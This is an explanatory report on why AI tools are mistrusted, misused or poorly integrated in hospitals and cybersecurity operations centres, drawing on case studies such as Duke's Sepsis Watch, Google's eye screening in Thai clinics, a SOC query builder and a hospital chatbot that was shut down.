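# Mistrust, misuse and integration failures of AI in hospitals and cybersecurity teams

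## AI tools in hospitals and security operations centres, and what "sociotechnical" means

Hospitals and cybersecurity teams use artificial intelligence (AI) for much the same purpose, which is to pick out the few dangerous cases from many harmless ones and pass them to a person who decides what to do. In a hospital, the case is a patient. In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks, investigates alerts and responds to attacks, it may be a login, a file or a burst of traffic. Many of these tools disappoint. Staff ignore them, follow them when they are wrong, get more output than they can handle, or use unapproved tools instead. A better model would fix some of these failures, but others come from how an organisation has arranged the work around the model.

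### What the tools do

The oldest kind of AI tool in hospitals is the risk score, a number that estimates a patient's chance of some bad event, which software calculates from their electronic health record. Image readers mark suspected disease on X-rays and scans. Note-takers turn conversations or dictation into draft entries for the record, and chatbots answer questions in ordinary language. Both now usually run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* (Ahmed, 2025) reports that AI already influences decisions in areas including imaging, triage, treatment selection and remote monitoring, sometimes before there is solid evidence to support its use.

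Companies have used machine learning to detect spam, malicious software and intrusions for a couple of decades (Abbas, Michael and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Cybersecurity*). Alert-ranking tools sort a SOC's alerts by likely seriousness. Query writers, which are more recent, turn an analyst's plain-English question into a search in the log database's specialised language. An investigation agent is a language model with access to other software, so it can look up an address, pull the relevant logs and draft a verdict before anyone opens the alert.

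### A sepsis alert, from data to decision

Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can shut down a patient's organs. In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model with a tablet application. The model is old by current standards, but its developers recorded in unusual detail who does what. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) gives the technical and clinical steps, and *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes the relationships those steps depended on.

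When a patient arrives in the emergency department, the software pulls new entries from the health record every five minutes, and every hour the model re-estimates the chance that the patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A score above 60% turns the patient's card red on a tablet, and a patient who already meets the criteria gets a black card. A rapid response nurse, who also has patients to see elsewhere in the hospital, watches the tablet. The nurse reads the chart and telephones the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of that patient's care. If the physician agrees that this is sepsis, emergency staff give the treatment and the nurse tracks each item until it is complete. If not, the nurse moves the card to a list of screened patients. The nurse has no authority to diagnose or treat, and must telephone the physician before moving any card.

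*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, reports that about 14 patients a day met the criteria during the six-month pilot and another 7 were at high risk. At the 60% threshold, only 20% of alerts were correct (the positive predictive value), so when a physician took a call about a red card, the patient probably did not have sepsis.

The physician is responsible for the decision, which has long precedent in American law. The developers kept responsibility for the software, and an external board oversaw its safety. This division was less clear in practice, during phone calls. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians in early 2019. One nurse recalled that physicians at first suspected the calls were related to lawsuits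 and feared a malpractice claim if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis.

### A network alert, from data to decision

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual route of an alert through a security operations centre (SOC). The account is general, so the following example is invented for this report: at three in the morning, an office computer starts sending large files to an address it has never contacted before.

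An intrusion detection system detects the traffic. Some systems compare traffic with the signatures of known attacks, while others look for departures from normal behaviour. A second program, which collects logs from across the organisation, adds context and issues an alert with a priority. A Tier 1 analyst, who is often junior, first checks the alert against intelligence about current threats and the importance of the machine, then dismisses it as a false positive or escalates it. Tier 2 analysts investigate and repair the damage. Tier 3 analysts, the most experienced, handle major incidents and hunt for intruders that no alert has revealed. The team might respond by disconnecting the computer from the network, which software can do automatically by following a prepared "playbook".

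AI can be used at any of these stages, to rank the alert, write the log search or draft the analyst's conclusion. Dismissal is the weak point, because an alert that a Tier 1 analyst dismisses normally goes no further, whereas a nurse at Duke must speak to a physician before setting a flagged patient aside. Responsibility for a wrong dismissal is also less settled than in medicine. Habibzadeh and colleagues give the Tier 4 analyst, who manages the centre, the duty to reduce risk and comply with regulation. Whether that manager or the junior analyst who closed the alert is blamed for missing it depends largely on the employer.

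### Coal mines and joint optimisation

The idea that designers should treat people and machinery as one system comes from British coal mining. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) gives a first-hand account. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a social research organisation in London, was studying how to raise productivity in British industry. The newly nationalised coal mines kept adding machines, but output did not keep pace. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery and found men in one seam working in small groups that exchanged roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. They had low absence, few accidents and high output. In the rest of the pit, mechanisation had brought large crews, one task per man and coercive supervision. The self-supervising groups had shown that this arrangement was a choice, though most engineers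 thought the machines required it.

Trist, Higgin and colleagues later measured the difference in *Alternative Work Organizations*, which compared two coal faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On one, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and its own pay. On the other, 41 men shared all the tasks and a single pay packet. The divided team spent 32% of its time on work outside the main tasks, mostly dealing with problems one group had caused another. For instance, men who were paid by the yard cut left coal behind for the next shift to dig out. After allowances for the thickness of the coal and for worse haulage, the divided face produced 78% of its potential output and the shared one 95%. Absence was 20% on the divided face and 8.2% on the shared one. This comparison covers only one pair of coal faces, and the researchers estimated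 the potential output themselves. They claimed to have established the direction of the effect but not its size, which seems right.

Trist's colleague Fred Emery turned the finding into a principle called joint optimisation. The technical part of a workplace follows the laws of nature and the social part follows human purposes, but each needs the other to produce anything. An organisation that perfects only one will get a worse result overall. A sociotechnical system consists of people, tasks, rules and technology that depend on one another, so that changing one changes the others. Trist called hospitals "inherently socio-technical", and the Tavistock researchers tried their ideas in one, on an experimental ward where a group of nurses would take charge of a group of patients, but doctors and administrators resisted. In security, the word usually has a looser meaning, which Abbas and colleagues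 describe as the interplay between users, technology and processes.

The management researchers Robert Bostrom and Stephen Heinen applied the principle to computer systems in 1977. They complained that people who study failed systems list the symptoms and propose remedies without asking what caused the failure. Rieskamp, Budnik and Mirbabaie (2025), in *Why AI Deployment Fails in Organisations*, reviewed 91 studies of AI's social and behavioural effects and concluded that the habit persists. Their account of the causes comes from reading that literature, so it still needs testing on real deployments. More generally, sociotechnical theory explains failures well afterwards but does not predict which arrangement of nurses, telephones and thresholds will work in a hospital.

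### Why a model can pass its tests and still fail

Sepsis Watch did well in testing. The probability that it ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, which is the standard measure, was 0.88 on held-back records and 0.94 on six months of later emergency visits. The developers improved the model's performance by including data on clinicians' actions, such as whether someone had ordered a test or given an antibiotic, alongside data on patients' physical condition.

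One physician told Sandhu and colleagues that the phone would reliably ring with a sepsis warning an hour after they ordered blood cultures, which doctors order when they suspect infection. The call interrupted the physician without telling them anything new, but a test on old records may well count the same warning as a correct early detection. An accuracy score would not have revealed this problem, because it measures how well the model ranks patients and doesn't account for what the doctor already knows. The account is one doctor's impression, from a small group of volunteers that included four people who had helped design the programme.

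A model can also fail because the new setting differs from the one its training data came from. Ahmed cites Watson for Oncology, a treatment adviser that IBM trained mainly on synthetic cases from a single cancer centre. Its recommendations clashed with clinical standards elsewhere. Or a model may solve the wrong problem. Duke's clinicians believed that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up rather than late detection, which is why much of Sepsis Watch is a checklist for treatment that has already begun.

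*Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) uses "sociotechnical harm" to mean both damage from broken systems and damage from systems that work as intended but encounter people their makers did not plan for, such as when a triage robot meets a patient who is hard of hearing. Regulators who approve medical AI look mostly at safety, clinical performance and efficacy, and give far less attention to this kind of harm.

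### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described four ways people deal with automation: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Researchers still use these terms. The hospital examples below come from Duke, and the examples from security operations centres are hypothetical.

| Term | Meaning | Hospital | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | An operator chooses to switch automation on or off | A nurse opens Sepsis Watch, reads the chart and calls the physician | An analyst asks for a log search, checks it and runs it |
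| Misuse | Over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions | Early in the pilot, staff may have given the model too much credence | An analyst closes an alert on the strength of an agent's summary, without opening the logs |
| Disuse | Neglect or under-use of automation | Staff cancelled 86% of the warnings from an earlier tool | Analysts mute a detector after weeks of false alarms |
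| Abuse | Designers and managers automate without due regard for the effect on people's performance | The earlier tool's pop-up fired over 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients | Managers install AI triage and halve the Tier 1 team, leaving too few people to check its verdicts |

Duke's earlier tool appears twice because abuse can lead to disuse, as Parasuraman and Riley observed. Calling it abuse is a judgement about the design; its makers presumably meant well. Parasuraman and Riley also traced much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set a threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Staff who dismiss a warning may therefore be acting sensibly.

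"Misuse" causes the most confusion because research on automation uses it to mean relying too heavily on a permitted tool, while in everyday speech it means improper use, such as a doctor pasting patient records into a forbidden chatbot. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, uses the technical sense, as does much later work.

From here on, *over-reliance* means depending on a tool more than its performance justifies. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of doing one's own checking. *Non-use* replaces "disuse" and means leaving an available tool unused or ignoring its output. Two terms replace "misuse" in its everyday sense. *Unapproved use* is using a tool that the organisation has not authorised, and *off-purpose use* is using a tool for a question or decision it was not built or tested for. An example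 of off-purpose use would be a hospital running Sepsis Watch in intensive care without further evaluation, which its developers warned against.

### Calibrated trust

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour and can go wrong as over-reliance or non-use. It defines trust as the expectation that a person or machine will help someone who has something to lose reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a tool and still have no time to use it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves.

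Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the tool's capabilities, and it tends to lead to over-reliance. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system for about 24 hours as the ship went off course and finally ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the tool's capabilities, and it tends to lead to non-use. *Mistrust* here has the broader meaning of doubt about a tool, whether or not the tool's performance warrants it.

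Resolution and specificity also matter in practice. Trust has good resolution when a real change in a tool's capability brings a matching change in trust. It has good specificity when a user trusts particular functions to different degrees instead of trusting or rejecting the whole product. A clinician with calibrated trust in Sepsis Watch would expect sepsis in about one in five patients with a red card. That is enough to justify looking at the patient, but far too little to justify treatment based on the card alone. The nurses whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed trusted the tool more than the physicians did, but nobody compared their trust with the tool's record, so it is unclear which group was better calibrated.

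### How far the two sectors are alike

In both hospitals and SOCs, true events are scarce among the cases that staff must screen. Of 39,918 adults who came to Duke's emergency department between March and August 2018, 6.5% had sepsis, and in a SOC real attacks are usually a far smaller share of what the detectors flag. Staff in both settings also have limited time to act. American quality rules for sepsis call for dozens of steps within six hours of detection, and an intruder can move deeper into a network while an alert goes unreviewed. In both settings, the decision is attributed to one person. A lesson about thresholds, interruptions or blame in one sector is therefore at least a reasonable hypothesis about the other.

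It is only a hypothesis that findings from hospitals apply to security operations centres (SOCs), because attackers adapt to the tools that look for them and a disease such as sepsis does not. Abbas and colleagues note that attackers may corrupt the data from which a defensive system learns, or simply try to undermine analysts' confidence in it. A tool that earned a SOC analyst's trust last month may therefore not deserve it now.

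The harm also differs. A wrong decision about sepsis can injure a patient within hours, while a missed intrusion mostly hurts people indirectly, through stolen records or services that stop working. The harm is more direct when the network belongs to a hospital. Partly for that reason, medical software faces device regulation. Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device, which fits the rule that a physician must confirm every case. No comparable approval process checks how well an alert-ranking tool detects attacks before a SOC can buy it.

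Feedback also tends to come later in a SOC than in a hospital. A physician usually learns within hours or days whether a patient had sepsis, although experts who review the same records often disagree about the diagnosis. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may not find out for months, or ever, because the most capable intruders try to stay hidden. Late or missing feedback makes local validation, which means measuring a tool's performance on an organisation's own cases, harder in a SOC than on a ward. It also gives analysts less evidence for deciding how far to trust the tool. Even at Duke, where the diagnoses did become known, several physicians had to ask for feedback on the cases they had missed and the model had caught.

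## Tools that do not fit the work they enter

Workflow fit is how well a tool's inputs, timing, outputs and demands match the way the work is done. Even a tool with an accurate model may need data that nobody collects, deliver its result after the decision, answer a slightly different question from the user's, or take more work than it saves. The Sepsis Watch calls that one Duke physician described as late are an example of poor timing.

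People easily mistake poor fit for an inaccurate model or a badly trained user, because the complaint in each case is that the tool doesn't work. Asking what would fix the problem helps tell them apart. If the output is wrong even when the data are good and the user understands the tool, the problem is the model. If a trained colleague gets good results from the same tool in the same room, the user needs training. If neither a better model nor more training would help much, but changing the tool's form, location or schedule would, the problem is fit.

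DHInsights' *Workflow refinement, not model performance, drives successful AI adoption* (2026) gives an example from MedStar Health, an American hospital group that uses a language model to match orthopaedic patients with the right kind of specialist. MedStar's clinicians wanted patients to answer 16 questions before booking, but patients did not want to answer any. After MedStar cut the list to four, without changing the model, more patients booked appointments. The account comes from the executive in charge and gives no booking figures, so it is weak evidence.

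The causes often occur together. If a nurse's photographs come out blurred, practice, a darker room or a model that tolerates more blur would each help. Whether to call such a case a misfit depends partly on which change would be easiest to make.

### Eleven challenges and three routes

*Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) gives the most systematic list of ways that tools fail to fit the work. It defines a sociotechnical challenge as a clash between a tool, as people develop and use it, and the norms, habits of thought and equipment that shape professional work. It counts only problems that appear during use, so it leaves out faults in training the model and ethical risks in the abstract. It presents the eleven challenges in the order a care worker meets them.

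| Stage | Challenge | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data inconsistencies | Data arrive in a different form or unit from the one the model expects | A hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test while installing a tool that warns of deteriorating patients |
| | Poor environmental conditions | The workplace spoils the data | Nurses photographed eyes in rooms that were not dark |
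| | Data restrictions | Law, ethics or policy puts useful data out of reach | An Indian health programme wanted to find people excluded from care because of caste, without recording caste |
| Interpreting output | Hidden predictors | Staff have relevant information that the model lacks | Staff who notice visual cues missing from the data rely less on the tool |
| | Mismatched objectives | The model predicts something other than what staff are deciding | Child welfare workers look for immediate danger, while their tool predicted the long-term risk of another referral |
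| | Decision point disconnect | The output does not reach the person deciding | Overworked nurses had no time to print computer-generated medical histories for the doctors |
| Initiating action | Insufficient causal information | Staff ask what to do, but the tool can only predict | Staff tried to choose care services from the factors behind a risk score |
| | Value conflicts | The tool exposes a disagreement about the organisation's values | Testing a tool for eye doctors started a dispute over a clinician's right to dissent |
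| Several stages | Disrupted workflows | The tool changes who talks to whom | A sepsis tool removed the need to discuss a diagnosis face to face |
| | Limited understanding | Users cannot tell how the tool reached its output | Radiologists struggled with predictions that contradicted their own reading |
| | Additional labour | The tool creates work that nobody did before | Care workers had to collect and enter data for the model |

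Earlier writers had two explanations for such problems. The first is that designers build for a simplified picture of the work. The second, which the computer scientist Mark Ackerman called the social-technical gap, is that software is too rigid to support the work even when designers understand it. Reinmund and colleagues accept both explanations but object that neither gives users any part in the outcome, so they propose three ways a challenge can arise.

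"Determining design" covers how an organisation's priorities are negotiated into features of a tool. If managers far from the patient choose what the model will predict, they may pick long-term cost savings, and frontline staff then get a score that is irrelevant to today's decision. "Grappling with constraints" covers the limits of data and technology. A model selects the factors that best predict a fall, but these may not be factors that anyone can change. "Deviating from scripts" covers how users improvise after launch. A care worker who sees that a patient looks frail may disregard the score. The designers did not plan for this, but it may be the right decision.

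The evidence for this is broad but rather thin in places. Reinmund spent over 100 hours between December 2022 and May 2023 observing an English social welfare organisation as it introduced a model to help prevent falls among older people. The team held 53 interviews there, and the listed interviewees are data scientists, project managers, consultants and service administrators, not the carers who visit older people. The team then reviewed 22 long-term studies of tools in use, published between 2017 and 2024, and ran five workshops with 15 practitioners, who mainly sorted the challenges by when they arise. Two of the 22 studies describe the falls programme that Reinmund observed, so the evidence from that fieldwork is counted twice.

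Nobody has yet shown that the list predicts anything. It doesn't show which challenges are common or serious, its categories overlap, and Reinmund and colleagues call the three routes provisional. A fair test would be to use the list to predict problems before a launch, then compare those predictions with what happens. Without such a test, the next best check is to apply the categories to detailed cases, including one from outside care work.

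### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it isn't treated early. When Google tested its screening system in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but clinics were struggling to reach that target.

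*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how clinics screened for diabetic retinopathy without AI. A nurse photographed the patient's retinas and made a first assessment. Most nurses could tell that an eye was abnormal but not how severe the disease was. They emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and the answer typically took another week or two. Some sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually got a reply within days. Google's deep learning system could in principle grade a photograph in under ten minutes.

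The researchers, most of whom worked for Google, visited 11 clinics over eight months to observe and interview the nurses. The system accepted only photographs above a set quality, because it had been trained on good images and a poor one might hide signs of disease. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poorly lit rooms, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for the rejection rate. If that range reflects differences between clinics, local conditions must have mattered a great deal, since all the clinics used the same system.

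When the system rejected a photograph, staff referred the patient to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean a long journey and lost wages. This frustrated nurses when they believed the eye was healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

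Several nurses had hoped to use the system's results to support their judgement when doctors dismissed it. "They don't believe us," one said. When a photograph was rejected, the nurses had no result to show the doctor.

The model was still about as accurate as specialists. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured its performance on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the model was 94.7% accurate and the regional retina specialists who checked the same images were 93.5% accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model found 91.4% of the true cases and the specialists found 84.8%, a difference less likely to be due to chance. Both correctly cleared about the same share of healthy patients. The programme referred 31.5% of patients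 because of suspected disease, poor eyesight or ungradable photographs.

Rejecting bad photographs probably raised those accuracy figures. Grading every photograph would have suited the clinics better but caused more mistakes, so the system's makers were trading fit against accuracy when they set the quality threshold. Buyers of such a tool need to know both its accuracy and the share of cases it leaves ungraded, because staff have to handle those cases themselves.

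The Thai trial also had successes. Nurses could tell a patient about a positive result immediately, and Emma Beede, who led the fieldwork, told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Because the researchers were evaluating their own employer's product, their unfavourable findings are more credible than their favourable ones.

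### What later eye screening changed

As a first remedy, the team amended its protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it also gave some of the work back to specialists, whose scarce time the system was supposed to save.

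Clinics in southern India made retakes part of the routine. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, studied the same Google system at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. By 2023, it had screened about 600,000 people. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye. If none could be graded, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupil and show more of the retina.

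The system still could not grade 947 (20.9%) of the 4,537 photographs the researchers sampled. A panel of American ophthalmologists found 596 (13.1%) of the same photographs ungradable. The system's figure was 32.5% among patients over 60, perhaps because older people more often have cloudy lenses or pupils that do not open fully. Among the photographs it could grade, it detected 97.0% of the severe cases. It graded the other severe cases as moderate disease and still referred them to a specialist. Brant and colleagues note that a hospital could in principle lower the quality threshold, although the makers had set it to protect diagnostic accuracy.

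The Indian figure is close to the "more than a fifth" from Thailand. The two samples differ in cameras, patients and method, so the comparison is rough, but there is little sign that the rejection problem went away. However, staff handled rejections better.

A recent pilot in New Zealand met some of the same trouble with different products. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes 18 months of attempts to bring AI screening to Pacific communities through seven primary care practices. Lay health workers took the photographs with mobile cameras and needed several weeks of in-person support before they felt confident. Patients might have to come back if their images were not good enough for the AI. Those were training problems, but most of the others were not. Local systems could not share images with other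 services, and staff had to enter each patient's next appointment by hand. New Zealand also grades retinopathy on its own scale, which does not map directly onto the American and British scales that most commercial tools use. The team found manual workarounds but judged that many of them would prevent a wider rollout. The paper is the project leaders' own account and reports no measurements.

Despite these problems, health services have good reason to persist with AI screening. People who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up as those in a comparison group, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's announcement *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Google and a local partner, Perceptra, plan to screen about a million people in Thailand over ten years, according to Nation Thailand's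 *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025).

### A query builder in a security operations centre

The Thai trial is a weak test of the framework because Reinmund and colleagues used the trial to build their list. A SOC that played no part in building the list offers a better test. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two doctoral students in the SOC of a multinational company for six months in 2025. The students joined meetings, did some of the analysts' work and built tools with them. The 18 participants included the SOC's director and members of neighbouring security teams.

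The analysts regularly had to write searches of the company's logs in a specialised query language. During the study, their security vendor released an AI query builder for this. It had no access to some of the company's most important event logs, and the analysts could not supply them, so it could only write searches like the examples in the online documentation.

The students built their own version, which at first did little better. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds stored documents relevant to a request and adds them to the model's prompt. For each request, the tool fetched the three closest example queries, and the model used them to write a new one. Almost all the stored examples came from the vendor's website. The students had written only one themselves, after investigating an alert about excessive login failures, and the output was noticeably worse when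 the model did not use it.

The tool also had no place for details of the alert. If an account fails to log in 200 times overnight, for example, a useful search needs the account name, the machine and the hours. Without such details, the model filled the fields with generic or invented values. Analysts could have typed the details into the prompt box, but they did not want to mix log data with their instructions.

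The students added a separate box for logs and included queries from the analysts' own work in the stored examples. Collecting these queries was slow because it gave busy analysts another task, and it succeeded only after the students took a template to the SOC director and analysts were told to contribute. Hahn and colleagues report that analysts then used the tool more often and found it much less disruptive. One said it seemed better than the vendor's.

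The asset discovery tool was meant to find computers that had stopped reporting to the vendor's security platform, since an attacker on such a machine might go unseen. Analysts did this by hand, pulling status records from the platform, matching them with internal databases to find each computer's owner, and emailing the owners. The first version of the tool saved them very little work because they still had to give the data to the model themselves. To be useful, the model had to fetch the records on its own.

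The company's AI governance team had approved a proposal that covered only data on the server running the model. Letting the language model call other internal systems needed a new proposal, with rules for authentication and authorisation. Work on the tool paused while the students drafted one, but the discussions ended without further approval. Analysts kept using the tool by hand, slowly and on limited hardware. Hahn and colleagues' claim that it "integrated well" is generous, since it rests on a participant's comment that mentions two successful uses, and the tool's main function was never approved.

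Hahn and colleagues' evidence for the query builder is better but still weak. They give no counts of use before and after the changes, and they had no comparison group. The students who built the tools also judged how well analysts received them. Analysts may have used the query builder more because it had improved, because their director had taken an interest, or because two friendly researchers kept asking about it. Follow-up conversations after the students left suggest that some use continued, although one analyst reported not using the tool every day. The most convincing part of the study is the diagnosis of the early failure, because the invented values can be traced directly to information the model did not have.

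### Whether a framework for care work covers the SOC

Most of the SOC's problems match one of the eleven challenges. Two were data restrictions, since the vendor's tool could not reach the company's logs and the governance team's rules kept the asset discovery tool away from internal systems. Writing examples for the query builder was additional labour. The missing alert details resemble a hidden predictor, since the analyst had information that the model lacked. A care worker with such information can discount a risk score, but an analyst has to correct the query before it is useful.

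The routes also apply here. The vendor designed its builder for every customer at once, an example of determining design. The students had to grapple with the constraint of limited hardware. Deviating from scripts is harder to find because the students changed the tool whenever analysts departed from the plan, which is one advantage of building a tool alongside its users.

The pathway from Reinmund and colleagues fits less well in three places. They assume that the tool is already deployed and producing output, so their pathway only partly covers a project that stalls at the approval stage. Their examples are mostly scores and recommendations, which a person accepts or sets aside, whereas a language model produces a draft that someone must check. An invented value in a query is an error in the output as well as a sign that the tool does not fit the work. Finally, they treat changes in data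 as accidental, such as those caused by a hospital's switch to a more sensitive blood test, but in security an attacker may change the data on purpose.

Delay causes problems in both sectors, but no category in Reinmund's list fits it exactly. The closest is decision point disconnect, because a late result may arrive after the decision has been made. Slow uploads in Thailand and slow hardware in the SOC don't count as poor environmental conditions in Reinmund's sense, because they didn't spoil the photographs or the queries. A SOC manager could still use the list as questions to ask before buying a tool, but would need to add some about speed, permissions and attackers.

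### Which misfits a stronger model would remove

Both cases involved models that are weak by current standards. Google built its retinal system in the 2010s. The SOC used Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, because confidentiality rules required a model on the company's own infrastructure and the students could get only part of one graphics processor. The students compared four models on five test requests. The largest, GPT-OSS 20B, was the only one to choose the right tool for one request, but it was too slow on the available hardware and ran past the 20-minute limit on another.

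Better models should ease the problems that come from poor or awkward data. A stronger image reader could grade some of the photographs that Google's system rejected. On the Indian figures, a system that matched the ophthalmologists would have cut the number of ungradable photographs from 947 to 596, or by a little over a third. A much larger reduction would require outperforming the specialists, and no model can grade a part of the retina that the photograph does not show. A capable language model might also detect when a laboratory has changed its units, take over some data entry, or answer users' questions about its output.

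A stronger model would improve the query builder, because it would be more likely to leave a field blank or prompt the user for the account name than to invent one. But it still could not supply the right name without access to the alert. Even with access to local information, a more capable model might not use it. In the students' tests, GPT-OSS 20B sometimes answered from its training instead of from the stored examples.

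Several of the eleven challenges have little to do with the model's capability. If managers have chosen the wrong thing to predict, more accurate predictions won't correct that choice. A more accurate medical history doesn't help a doctor if the nurse has no time to print it. Staff who want to know which service would prevent a fall need evidence of that service's effects, which records of who fell may not contain. Improving the tool may intensify disputes about a clinician's right to disagree with it, because disagreement becomes harder to defend.

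Data restrictions may also matter more with stronger models. An investigation agent that could look up the account, pull the logs and find a computer's owner would avoid much of the copying that made the SOC's tools awkward. But it would need the kind of access to internal systems that the company's governance team had not approved.

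## The labour, rules and infrastructure a tool depends on

Most AI tools rely on labour, permissions and systems that their makers do not supply. Staff must keep the content current, explain the output to colleagues and notice when something breaks. Whoever controls the data must let the tool use it. The asset discovery tool, for example, stalled because it lacked permission to reach internal systems. Other systems, such as a hospital's health record or a SOC's log collector, must keep sending the data in a form the tool can read.

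A tool can launch without the labour, rules or infrastructure it needs, or lose them later. In the first case, use is low from the start, and better preparation might have prevented the failure. In the second, people use the tool until an upgrade, a new rule or a rival product changes the conditions around it, and then use falls even though the model has not changed. Preparation helps less with this kind of failure, because the organisation needs someone whose job includes finding out what other departments plan to change. Telling the two apart requires a dated record of events, because from outside both look like a tool that staff abandoned.

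### A chatbot in a 2,000-bed hospital

*Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, 2026) traces a chatbot from pilot to closure at a government hospital in Southeast Asia with about 2,000 beds. Staff typed questions into a phone app and got answers from the hospital's directory, duty rosters, drug lists, laboratory catalogue or clinical guidelines. Yeow's team interviewed 16 people, 12 of them users, and read the minutes of 19 meetings between the hospital's innovation centre and the supplier, a start-up the paper calls ChatAI.

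The emergency department tried the chatbot from May 2020 to mid-2021. Finding roster information took five to ten seconds with it, down from two to three minutes. The innovation centre proposed extending the app to the whole hospital, but that project began only in April 2023 and went live on 11 December 2023. By then the hospital had introduced a new electronic record and a shared folder system, which gave staff other ways to find information and removed part of the problem the pilot had solved.

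Managers were unsure whether one department's gains would carry over to other departments, so they bought 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff, with the option of 2,000 in the second year. Senior physicians got the licences first, but many saw no use for the app because they could already find the information on their office computers. Government data security rules also required the hospital to run the chatbot on a secure cloud service, which added set-up costs and monthly fees.

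Representatives in each department had to select, upload and update the chatbot's content on top of their existing work, with no obvious direct benefit to themselves. The pharmacy had converted its spreadsheets into PDFs to protect the data, but the chatbot could not extract an answer from a PDF. Staff who asked about a drug got the file as an attachment and had to search it themselves.

After this poor start, the innovation team moved licences from inactive users to residents, junior doctors and nurses, who spend their shifts walking around the hospital. It ran workshops and uploaded material these users needed, such as the residency handbook. Activations and queries rose fourfold.

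The agency that managed the hospital's IT then told the team that an agency representative had to approve all further uploads. Departments had to submit a form for each upload, and the agency could not keep up with the requests. Around July 2024, the hospital replaced its roster system. Users looked up rosters more than anything else, but the new roster app had no integration tool, and a government whitelist of web domains ruled out a connection anyway. Without current rosters, users could not tell whom to contact, and many switched to the new app. Meanwhile, some departments had begun sharing documents through the folder system, which also worked on phones.

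At the end of the first year, the innovation team compared costs with benefits, judged the chatbot significantly underused and recommended shutting it down. The hospital did so on 28 February 2025, less than fifteen months after launch.

### Which steps the hospital could have avoided

Choosing senior physicians as the first users was the most obvious mistake and the easiest to correct. A few conversations with them before the launch would probably have shown that they did not need a phone app for information they had on their desks.

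The limit on licences is easier to defend, since managers had evidence from only one department. But with one licence for every six employees, representatives were updating material that most of their colleagues could not open, which gave them little reason to do it well. Giving the same 1,000 licences to everyone in a few departments would have been a fairer test at no extra cost, although nobody knows whether it would have succeeded.

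A newer model would have solved the PDF problem, because current language models can usually read such files, but it would not have affected the approval queue. The agency described the approval step as part of the hospital's data control regulation, so the team could presumably have learned of it before the launch, and Yeow's team advises hospitals to consult regulators early for this reason. Early warning would not have shortened the queue by itself, but the agency might have agreed to a lighter check for routine updates, because the chatbot's listed content was rosters, guidelines and drug information, not patient records.

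Losing the roster feed probably did the most damage, because so many queries depended on it. Yeow's team recommends that hospitals forecast changes to their other systems before they adopt an AI tool. A forecast could not have created the missing connection here, but it might have led managers not to buy the chatbot, which would have saved the hospital the expense.

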